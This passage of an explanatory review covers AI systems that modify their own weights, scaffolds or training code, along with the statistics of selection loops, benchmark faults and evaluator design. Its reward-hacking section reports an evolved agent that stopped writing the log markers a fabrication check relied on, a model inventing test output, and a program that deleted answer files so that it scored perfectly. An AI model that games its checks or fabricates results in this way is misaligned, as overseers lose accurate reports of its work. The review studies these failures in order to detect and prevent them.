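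| 3 and 4 | No edit to test | Withdrew | – |
| 5 and 6 | 0.2 points each | Withdrew | – |
| 7 | No edit to test | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | 2.5 points | Submitted | 63.8% |

Session 8 produced the largest gain, from 57.2% to 63.8%. Of the 3,920 answers, 439 were correct only with the edit and 182 only without it. Although this is the best of eight attempts, a difference that large is unlikely to be luck. Session 2 also produced a clear improvement, but the gain from session 1 could easily be chance. If the withdrawn sessions count as zero, the average gain is about 1.4 points per session.

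Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions. This is partly due to the order of the sessions, which differed only in their random seeds. Each submitted edit replaced the last without being compared with it. If session 8 had happened to come first, the same procedure would have replaced its edit with weaker ones. The check on reserved problems could not have prevented this, since sessions 1 and 8 had the same result on it.

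Yao cites the five withdrawals as a sign that this kind of editing is brittle. They show that good edits are hard to find, but withdrawing was also correct, because the instructions told the model to submit nothing if no edit helped. In sessions 5 and 6, the model followed the evidence against an edit it had chosen.

The successful edits mainly helped the model finish its answers before running out of tokens. Some of its layers keep a running summary of the text and let old information fade. The edit from session 8 added 0.5 to a setting in all 48 of these layers. According to the model's explanation, this makes old information fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. That drop is about as large as the gain in accuracy, so the edit probably taught the model little new mathematics.

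### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The 2-billion-weight model wrote that it was a text model with no weights to edit, and nine-tenths of the code it ran failed. The 4-billion model tested its edits 17 times. The edited version solved no problems in any test, while the original solved 40% to 50%, yet the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model added random noise to its weights and tested the result only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not detect a loss of accuracy. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

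The researchers conclude that the ability to improve oneself emerges with scale, but the evidence on the models' own weights is limited because each smaller model had only one complete session. The 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit as the others. It succeeded only in later sessions with a shorter limit, where each test took less compute and it could run more of them. The comparison under equal limits does show that the largest model recognised a failed edit, while the 9-billion-parameter model did not.

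In a second task, the researchers took a copy of each model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with very strong noise. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. The 27-billion-parameter model first tested repairs to the early layers, which didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 for a matrix in layer 30, which was the damaged one, and no more than 162 for any other.

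The model capped all weights beyond 15 times the median, both in that matrix and in 19 others that it had wrongly flagged as suspect. The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%. Accuracy over six image benchmarks also rose, from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model, although the session had never used images. All three smaller models left their copies' accuracy at zero.

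This is impressive debugging, but the fault was easy to spot once the model checked the right statistic. Weaker noise in the same rows had little effect on the model, so the researchers used noise strong enough to leave extreme values. The undamaged model also did the repair. The damaged copy had failed all 64 of its diagnostic problems and could hardly have fixed itself.

### When the edited weights write the next edit

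In Ling and colleagues' system, Self-WSP, an edit that passes its tests changes both the model that solves problems and the model that proposes the next edit. Fan and colleagues had left this step for later work. Self-WSP uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that Astra had edited.

The model is given a catalogue of 318 blocks of weights and picks one or two. It then receives summary statistics for them, up to 64 of their values, and results on practice questions, and proposes an operation, such as multiplying some of the weights by a number. Unlike Astra, it cannot run its own analysis. A fixed outer loop applies the edit to a copy of the model and tests the copy on two batches of practice questions. The loop adopts the edit if the copy solves enough extra questions across the two batches combined and does no worse on either.

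| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Best self-edited model | 62.2% | 32.2% |
| Best edit by GPT-6 Astra | 66.9% | 49.5% |

The best results come from the luckiest of many runs. Ling and colleagues also picked six runs per test in advance and reported all of them. These runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500, which is still a lot for a model that received no training.

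The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. In its most successful single proposal, it multiplied one block of weights by −1.979, the mean of another block, and explained that it was undoing a multiplication by that number, which would have required division. Another explanation consisted only of "The cost of one chair is $11", a sentence left over from a practice question. When the catalogue listed the blocks in order, 62% of valid edits went to the first layer, at the top of the list, compared with only 2.9% when the order was random.

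Random search, given the same number of edits and the same rules for keeping them, reached 32.8% on GSM8K, against 31.9% for the model's own edits. On MATH-500 it found no improvement, while the model's edits reached 17.3%. The model's proposals are therefore somewhat better than chance, but much of the improvement comes from the outer loop discarding the bad ones.

The crucial test is whether an edited model becomes better at editing. In the full system, the edited weights propose the next edit. Ling and colleagues also ran a version in which the original weights proposed every edit and only the solver changed. On average, it did about as well as the full system. Runs that continued for more rounds mostly stalled, and the researchers conclude that the model did not get better at editing.

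A more capable editor might give a different result. Self-WSP let a very weak editor change itself, while Fan and colleagues kept a much stronger one fixed. Fan and colleagues propose letting the edited 27-billion-parameter model run the next session, but they want a person to approve every self-edited model before anyone uses it.

### Does the editor need to understand the weights?

A higher score does not show whether an editor understood the network or searched until something worked. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* raises this concern after finding that a language model identified small networks mostly from simple arithmetic on nearby weights and prior knowledge, without tracing how the networks compute their answers.

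Yao removes the language model altogether. His fixed program looks for matrices with extreme values and caps them, much as the 27-billion-weight model did in its repair. It also chooses among several other standard edits by measuring the network. Yao reports that it chose a suitable edit in 83.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a language model of 27 billion weights with the same tools. If a fixed program can make these repairs, they are weaker evidence of insight than they seem, though people had to know which repairs to include.

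Other results vary with the task. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) asked frontier models to write the effect of a few worked examples into a weaker model's weights. The edited models were as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples, including with LoRA, but did worse when the wording of the questions changed. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested frontier agents on 42 editing tasks. The agents could read small networks and write working control programs as weights, but could not yet patch language models. That failure is hard to reconcile with the large gains on Qwen models, unless those gains depend on a fault that is unusually easy to repair.

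### Writing the code that trains a successor

A language model can also influence the weights of the next model by helping to write the code that trains it. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini is a small example. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have used older models to help in this way for years.

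The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, and in September it added an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* report the main numbers. Anthropic produced all of these figures by measuring its own work.

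| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher who had gone wrong | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, a later model |
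| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

Merged code is code that has become part of the company's software. The 80% covers the whole codebase, so it does not measure how much of the training code Claude wrote. Anthropic accepts that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It judges that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

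The speed-up test is closer to the work of building a successor. Each new Claude model receives the same code for training a small model and has to make it run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test has a clear score and a known goal, as did the tasks on which evolved programs also did well. It does not show that Claude could make the training of a frontier model anywhere near 52 times faster, because engineers have already optimised that code heavily.

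A model's ability to judge what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic tested it by taking research sessions in which a person was about to make a mistake and asking the model for the next step. This selection favours the model, because the researcher's choice was poor in every case. The test did not measure how often the model would make a mistake in sessions where the researcher chose well.

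### What people still decide

The September index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. In August 2026, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and 26% was at AL4.

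Anthropic states that no area it measured had reached AL5, the level at which the system would find a problem, decide how to address it, build and test a solution, and put it into use. At AL4, a person chooses the task before Claude starts. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

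Other companies describe a similar division of labour. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March that people were gradually becoming less involved in improving xAI's Grok models, but ABC News reported no comparable measurements for that claim.

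This way of working comes closer than the experiments with edited weights to having the changed part write the next change. Once Anthropic has trained a new Claude, that model can write code for training the next, and it may be a much better programmer than the one before. But the model does not change its own weights when it writes this code, and people choose its tasks and oversee the work. The published figures also do not separate Claude's contribution to a successor from the effects of more computing power, better data and the researchers' own ideas.

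## How the score limits and misleads the process

An outer loop gets nearly all its evidence about a version from its evaluator. An edit that makes the bug-fixing agent's code easier to maintain gets no credit if the agent still solves 12 of 60 bugs. If a few lucky guesses raise that number to 15, the loop counts the edit as an improvement.

### When the best score is partly luck

Suppose a loop produces 80 versions of an agent and none of the edits makes any difference, so every version truly solves 20% of tasks. The evaluator tests each version on 60 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in one score, is

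$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{60}} \approx 0.052$$

or about 5 points. If the results are independent, the highest of 80 scores will on average lie about 2.4 standard errors above the true value. The best version will therefore appear to solve about 32% of tasks. A graph of the best score so far would climb from 20% to 32% during the run, although nothing had improved.

Luck on this scale can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's score of 50%. Zhang and colleagues measured that score on 200 tasks. For an agent that truly solves 20% of them, the standard error is less than 3 points, so a score of 50% would be more than ten standard errors too high. Luck may still have added a little, because an agent was tested on all 200 tasks only if it did well on 60 of them. If luck added five points to its score on those 60, it added 1.5 points to its overall score.

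On Polyglot the effect was probably larger. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes those 50. If it scored 38.0% on them again, it solved only about 29% of the others.

In a real search some versions are better than others, so the winner's lead is part skill and part luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the two parts. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the versions' true scores, $e$ the standard error of the test, and $\kappa_K$ the average value of the highest of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. With independent errors, the winner's measured score exceeds its true score by an average of

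$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

For 80 versions, $\kappa_K$ is about 2.4. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the test has a standard error of 5.2, the winner appears to be about 17.5 points above the average version. About 8.5 of those points are real and 9 are luck. Adding tasks to the test reduces $e$, which reduces the overstatement. Trying more versions raises $\kappa_K$, so a longer search with the same small test overstates the winner's score by more.

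Hu and Tang also measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new instructions, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current one on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

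The score can show a large gain when the system has not improved at all. When a newer model started from a good instruction, the reported gains from loops with 16 questions averaged 12.5 points at sorting questions by type and 14.1 points at sorting bank customers' queries. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

Testing the winner again on new tasks gives a fairer estimate. In the example with 80 identical versions, the winner would then score about 20% on average. Rerunning the old tasks would help less. It averages out the model's random choices, but a version that happens to suit those tasks would keep its advantage. The estimate also becomes biased again if the loop keeps using the new tasks to pick winners.

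Holding back even a small set of questions makes the reported gain more accurate. When Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions, the reported gain was no longer too high on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

A stricter rule for accepting changes can also block real improvements. With 16 questions, a rule requiring statistically significant evidence also rejected good instructions, which reduced the two Qwen models' real improvement on question types by 7.4 and 12.3 points. These experiments tested instructions, not agents that edit code. But agents take many random steps per task, which adds noise to their scores, and Hu and Tang's model predicts a larger overstatement when that noise differs between versions.

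### Faults in the benchmark

Retesting can't correct a score if the tasks are faulty. Many scores in this field come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 of these tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Because the audit covered only this harder subset, the result shows that at least 16% of the full benchmark is faulty.

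Most of the faulty tests reject correct work. In one task, the tests call a function by a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another, the report describes one bug, but the tests also check the fixes for two others.

The audit also found leaks. The projects and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of the tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, and stopped reporting the results.

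The audit casts the most doubt on comparisons between high scores. If the 82 faulty tasks can't be solved without inside knowledge, an agent that lacks it can't score above about 84%. Several recent systems score between 70% and 78%, close enough to that limit that a lead of a few points may come from memorization.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% is more reliable, because its first and best agents used the same frozen model and so had access to any fixes it had memorized. Memorization could still account for part of the gain, since an agent with better editing tools and three attempts can make more use of a fix that the model has partly memorized. OpenAI did not test that model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), for leaks, but the published examples of leaks come from Django and Astropy, two of the three projects in the machine's test. The agent's improvement on Polyglot, a different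 benchmark, is therefore important evidence that it became better at programming.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes that audit. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have too few tests, so an incomplete fix can pass. This is worse for a self-improving system than tests that reject good fixes, which mostly waste effort, because it favours versions of the system that leave work unfinished.

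### High scores without the intended result

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It doesn't require intent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of researchers' anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes simulated creatures that Karl Sims had evolved to move quickly. Some grew tall and gained speed by falling over. A program-repair system scored candidates by comparing their output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and the other candidates perfect scores.

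Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents. When its prompt became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that a project's tests had passed, and invented their output, when it hadn't run them. The invented results then became part of the agent's context, and according to Sakana AI, the agent later relied on them as evidence that its changes worked.

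The researchers made honest tool use the goal of a separate run. Each agent attempted three programming tasks and could earn two points on each, the first if an automatic check found no invented tool use and the second for using real tools every time it called the model. The check relied on markers that the agent's program wrote into its log whenever a tool really ran. If the model imitated a tool, it tended to copy these markers into its ordinary text, where the check could find them.

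Over 150 rounds, the machine found two promising agents. One averaged 1.67 out of 2.0 by partly solving the problem of invented tool use. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting claims about tools that had not run. The other agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits. Its program had stopped writing the markers that the check relied on, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent tool use, but the check could no longer detect it.

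Zhang and colleagues hid the check's code from the agents because reward hacking was more frequent when agents could see it. But the check relied on a log that the agent's own program wrote, so the agent could defeat the check without changing the check's code. The score alone would have ranked the false solution first, but people caught it because the archive keeps every edit.

Reward hacking is common in systems that optimise code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes it as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. In one experiment, a program created a new kind of list and redefined what its length meant. A language model reviewed each experiment beforehand for known loopholes, but new ones still appeared during the search.

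*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study that estimates how often this happens. Agents repeatedly revised programs using a test that took little compute, and the researchers then measured the results more realistically. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips, and 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems, the test score rose without a gain on the real task. The researchers count all of these as reward hacking, but some programs may have fitted the test too closely without exploiting a fault in it.

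Selection makes a single false score more harmful. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread its trick through the population. EURISKO's rule for claiming undeserved credit would have gained influence in much the same way. The paper's system, Vesper, has a separate agent read the code of each program that passes the evaluation, and bars any suspected of gaming the score from becoming parents.

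An inspector of this kind is another evaluator and can make mistakes. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to inspect published runs. The model flagged possible integrity problems in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations, but in earlier trials it missed a quarter of planted faults and flagged 6% of harmless edits.

Self-improvement does not always make reward hacking worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed one lineage of agents and measured how often each cheated on 38 chip-programming problems that the search had not used. Later agents cheated less often, even though the search had selected them only for their grades on other work. The study did not identify which edits caused the decline, so nobody can yet reproduce it deliberately.

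### Running out of tasks

Even a fair and accurate test stops being useful once the agents solve all of it. If two versions of the bug-fixing agent both solve 60 of 60 bugs, their scores don't show which would do better on harder ones. Progress may slow earlier, because when only three bugs remain unsolved, the score can rise only through improvements that help with those three.

Open-ended search offers a way to keep going by generating new tasks along with new solutions. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, did this with a simulated two-legged walker. It started with flat ground and a simple controller for the walker, then repeated these steps:

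1. It trained each controller on its own course.
2. It made altered copies of the courses, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps.
3. It discarded new courses that were too easy or too hard for the existing controllers and preferred those that differed most from earlier ones.
4. It tried controllers on one another's courses and moved a controller to a new course if it did better there than the current one.

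Controllers trained directly on some of the hardest courses failed to solve them. POET solved them because a controller could first learn useful skills on other courses. But POET could vary only the features people had provided, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, so it could not add a door or a ball.

OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removed much of this restriction by having a language model write tasks as code. The model reads descriptions of tasks that a simulated robot has learned or failed to learn, then proposes a new one. It writes code for the robot's environment and a test of success. A language model then compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, the robot trains on the task, and the result goes into the archive to guide later proposals.

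Newer systems apply the idea to language models. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), a model writes families of tasks, adjusts them based on how difficult they proved, and must validate each one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version of the Darwin Gödel Machine could also evolve its tasks together with its agents.

It is hard to decide which tasks are worth solving. Choosing them for novelty alone could produce endless sums with longer and longer numbers, and choosing them for difficulty alone could produce tasks like predicting the next roll of a die, which is hard but teaches nothing. OMNI-EPIC relies on a language model that has learned from human writing what people find interesting.

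*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) objects that what helps a person learn may not help an artificial learner. A system that follows human taste may also overlook subjects where people have no intuition yet. These are good reasons not to treat human taste as the final standard, but it is a reasonable guide for the bug-fixing agent, because people will use the software and decide which bugs matter.

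Generated tasks also need reliable tests. If human experts left faults in a benchmark they had reviewed three times, a model that writes thousands of tasks will probably leave more. Changing the tasks also makes progress harder to measure. An agent that solves 40% of this month's tasks may be better or worse than one that solved 50% of last month's, so researchers still need a fixed test to compare agents.

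### If the system could edit its own evaluator

Suppose the bug-fixing agent notices that a test rejects a correct fix because of a function's name. If it could edit the tests, it could correct this one so that later versions were scored more fairly. It could also add harder bugs once the old ones became easy, or add a check on whether its fixes are easy to maintain. But it could also delete a test that had found a real mistake. Correcting the faulty test and deleting the valid one would both raise the score, so a higher score wouldn't show which of the two the agent had done.

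Leaving the evaluator fixed also causes problems, because many evaluators are themselves trained models, such as graders of essays or proofs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a grader is reliable only on work like the examples it learned from. As the system improves, its output moves away from those examples, and the grader makes more mistakes that the system can exploit. Updating the grader along with the system may help, but the survey warns that the two can settle on a shared error. It adds that a grader trained only on a model's own judgements, without outside data, is often unreliable.

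Iacob and Jovanović (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a compromise in which agents and their evaluators evolve together. *VeriEvolve* (2026) explains that the machine limits changes to the evaluators by freezing each one for a stretch of the search, so all versions in that stretch face the same standard. A new evaluator can take over only after it is checked against reserved cases with known correct answers. This resembles the original Gödel machine's rule that a new goal must be better according to the old one, but here the standard is outside data.

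In one experiment, the machine evolved a proof writer for Olympiad-level problems and a grader that wrote its own marking scheme, with human grades as the outside standard. Iacob and Jovanović report that the grader beat fixed ones at a third of the search cost and that the proof writer it guided reached the best average score. In another experiment, evolved paper writers had 1.78 to 1.86 times the baseline's acceptance rate. A panel of AI judges decided which papers to accept, so this is weaker evidence that human reviewers would prefer them.

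A more radical proposal is to stop using task scores to choose changes. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), agents make several separate edits to the same parent, inspect the resulting code and combine the parts that fit together. This prevents a lucky score from deciding which edits survive, and it leaves the agent no test to exploit. But the choice now depends on the agent's own judgement, which could change if an edit alters how the agent reads code. Researchers would still need a separate test to find out whether the combined agent was better.

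*VeriEvolve* finds that all existing systems with changing evaluators keep some outside check, such as human grades or a benchmark. One group lets agents change their benchmark but uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, as a fixed judge of correctness. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. People can grade quality, but their grades are expensive, and a new grader may match a small set of them by luck. If the system reuses the same grades often enough, it will start selecting graders that suit those particular cases.

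## Telling apparent from genuine self-modification

Self-modification is genuine when a system makes a lasting change to itself that alters how it makes later changes. It is only apparent if the system can do more but the part that produces the changes stays the same. For example, if the bug-fixing agent saves a note on how to run a project's tests, it will fix that project's bugs faster, but the same model, tools and instructions will produce its next edit to itself. Genuine self-modification comes in degrees. If the agent improves its file-editing tool and then uses it on its own code, the change counts as genuine, although the same model still decides what to write.

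The table applies the four questions about self-rewriting to seven kinds of system.

| System | What can change | Who writes the change | Who or what accepts it | Does the changed part write the next change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill library | Stored functions and instructions | A frozen model | The model as judge, a test or a person | Barely: new skills can call old ones |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked blocks of a user's program, and some prompt instructions | Frozen Gemini models | An evaluator that people supply | No, apart from the prompt instructions |
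| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | The parent agent, at the request of a fixed model | Benchmark scores and fixed archive rules | In part: the new scaffold does, with the old model |
| Hyperagents | The scaffold, including the code that directs the editing | The parent's meta agent | Benchmark scores and fixed archive rules | In larger part, still with the old model |
| Self-rewriting of weights | The model's weights | The model | Tests in a fixed outer loop | Yes in Self-WSP, no in the sessions that Fan and colleagues ran |
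| Laboratory development | Training code and data, and so the next model's weights | People and the current model | People, using tests | Yes, from one model to the next, together with people |
| Gödel machine | All of its software | Its proof searcher | A proof checker, which a proven rewrite may replace | Yes, but nobody has built a full version |

A yes in the last column means only that a change can affect later ones. In Self-WSP, the model with edited weights generates the next edit, but its edits were no better than those generated with the original weights. The feedback is probably much stronger in laboratory development, though people do some of the work.

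### Getting better at getting better

Yampolskiy's distinction between self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement helps sort these cases. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, he classes evolutionary search over programs as self-improvement, the middle level. Such a search tunes software against a known measure of fitness, and he thinks it unlikely to produce a fundamentally more capable algorithm. He also borrows Yudkowsky's term "non-recursive optimisation" for an arrangement in which one component optimises another. ADAS fits that description, and AlphaEvolve mostly does too.

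At the top level, a system must get better at improving itself, and its gains must not shrink as it goes on. A system can meet one of these demands without the other. The hyperagents that moved from paper review to mathematics grading were better at making improvements than the initial hyperagent, so they met the first demand to some extent. Their progress then levelled off, so they did not meet the second.

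Yampolskiy also excludes gains that come from extra resources. A system that buys more memory runs better but doesn't get better at improving itself, whereas one that engineers a faster kind of memory might. By this standard, much of Gödel Agent's best score on mathematics problems doesn't count, because the agent got it by calling stronger models.

If a system replaces most of its code over many generations, it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Yampolskiy suggests that such a system is really trying to create a different system that serves the same goals better. People who disagree about whether today's agents modify themselves often disagree about what counts as part of the agent.

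### The scaffold as part of the agent

On the most generous view, the scaffold is part of the agent, so an agent that rewrites its own scaffold is genuinely modifying itself. Ren and colleagues define an agent as a foundation model coupled with a scaffold, and they count a lasting update to either as self-improvement if the agent itself brings it about.

There is a good argument for drawing the boundary there. The scaffold and the model both affect whether the bug-fixer reads the right file, runs the tests or tries again after a failure. Changing the scaffold therefore changes what the agent does, and if the agent uses the same scaffold to edit itself, the change also affects its later edits.

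A system with a frozen model may still genuinely modify itself. Every program relies on something it cannot rewrite. Even a Gödel machine does not rewrite its hardware, yet its self-modification still counts as genuine. On this view, the model is like a processor, a fixed base on which very different programs can run.

Some of the problem-solving can also move from the model into code. When Gödel Agent switched to a search program for its number puzzles, the model wrote the program but no longer had to solve the puzzles.

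### The scaffold as configuration

A stricter view holds that such an agent has only adjusted its settings, because a frozen model does the thinking. The generous view is weakest where it compares the model to a processor, because the model diagnoses the failure, thinks of a remedy and writes the code, while a processor only carries out the instructions it receives. If the model has never learned what a race condition is (a fault that depends on the timing of two processes), rearranging its prompts is unlikely to make it look for one.

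Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that an agent such as Gödel Agent depends on both its code and its model to work, so an agent that can rewrite only its code modifies itself only partially. The experiments with STOP support this, since its improver got better with GPT-4 and worse with GPT-3.5.

"Partially" is easier to defend than "not at all". A person who learns to write calculations down can solve problems that were too long to do mentally, although the brain doing the arithmetic is much the same. Calling this a mere change of settings would be odd. The strict view also implies that editing the weights should make the difference, but in Self-WSP it did not.

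### Improvement in the development process

Both views place improvement inside a single agent. K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that it is more likely to happen in the research and development that produces AI systems. This work consists of tasks, and AI can automate tasks. Automating these tasks, Drexler said in the workshop talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), leads to recursive improvement of the technology.

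In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) developed this into a model in which many systems each provide a service. One might write faster training code, another prepare data, and another test the resulting models, while people set the goals. No system has to rewrite itself, because each improves when the others help build its replacement. This process can produce agents, but they don't drive it.

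Drexler also argued that strongly self-modifying agents would become less useful as they became easier to build, because by then a collection of services would already have very general abilities. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes his later view that recursive improvement of AI looks much more inevitable than recursive self-improvement.

Yampolskiy cites J. Storrs Hall's suggestion that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to work on itself, since it could not compete with a company such as Intel. AlphaEvolve found a faster kernel for training Gemini, which is a small example of Drexler's process because the benefit went to later models rather than to the system that found it.

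If the boundary of the system is drawn widely enough, almost everything counts as self-improvement. Blacksmiths make hammers with hammers, and engineers have long designed computers on computers. Yampolskiy calls improvement by a team of people and machines indirect, and he doubts that it is self-improvement at all as long as the scientists themselves are not enhanced. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened yet. Drexler's account works without the word "self" but requires some measure of how strongly each round of improvement helps the next.

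### What transfer and fixed improvers show

Transfer tests and comparisons with a fixed improver both provide evidence on whether self-modification is genuine. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold from SWE-bench also worked well with models it had not evolved with. This supports counting the change as genuine self-modification, because a gain that survives a change of model must lie in the scaffold. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot transferred poorly, so its evolution looks much more like a choice of settings.

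A successful transfer doesn't show that the agent got better at modifying itself. A defender of the strict view can say that a good file-editing tool helps any model and a programmer could have installed it by hand. This also follows from Drexler's account, because a process with many parts depends on products that work outside the system that made them. Transferring the improver is more informative than transferring the finished scaffold. When the Hyperagents researchers transferred the improver, the evolved meta agents produced much larger gains than the first one had, with the same frozen model throughout. That is hard to explain if scaffold edits never affect the capacity to improve.

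The Darwin Gödel Machine kept about three-fifths of its gain when its improver was held fixed. For the generous view to be right, the remaining two-fifths must come from self-editing, which should add little or nothing under the strict view. The result favours the generous view, but only weakly because the comparison is limited. Self-WSP showed no such advantage from self-editing, but it used a much weaker model.

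The Darwin machine that people had customised by hand had a fixed improver, which did about as well as the hyperagents' editable one. This result gives some support to Drexler's account.

Scaffold edits therefore seem to be a limited form of genuine self-modification. They can alter how an agent makes later edits, but much of the measured gain would have come without this effect, and most of the skill behind the edits is in weights that the agent doesn't change.

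### Why a program can easily read itself

Before a program can rewrite its code, it has to obtain it. A program cannot contain a literal copy of its whole text, but it can store a template and fill it in. This line of Python prints exactly itself:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The part in quotation marks is a template for the line. The last command replaces `%r` with a quoted copy of the template, turns `%%` into `%`, and prints the result.

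The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938, his second recursion theorem. Write $\varphi_e$ for whatever the program with text $e$ computes. Let $f$ be any computable rule that turns every program text into some program text. Then there is a program $e$ such that

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

The program $e$ behaves like the program that $f$ produces from $e$'s own text. If $f$ turns a text into a program that prints that text, then $e$ prints its own text. If $f$ instead produces a program that edits the text and tests the result, then $e$ edits its own text and tests the edited version.

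The proof is short. For any program $u$, let $d(u)$ be a program that runs $u$ on $u$'s own text, treats the output as a new program and runs that. Some program $v$ computes $f(d(u))$ from $u$. Now let $e = d(v)$. Since running $v$ on its own text gives $f(d(v))$,

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{d(v)} = \varphi_{\varphi_v(v)} = \varphi_{f(d(v))} = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

A coding agent doesn't even need this construction. Its source files are in a folder, and it can open them like any others.

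### Why choosing the edit is hard

Kleene's theorem holds for every computable rule $f$, including one that deletes half the program. It guarantees access to the code but doesn't show how to choose a change.

Rice's theorem also limits what any general method of choosing can do. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Fixing at least 60% of a certain class of bugs is one such property. Moser and colleagues' result about automatic gates puts a similar limit on accepting changes. An agent can avoid the problem by testing each new version for a fixed time, but then it knows only how the version did on those tests.

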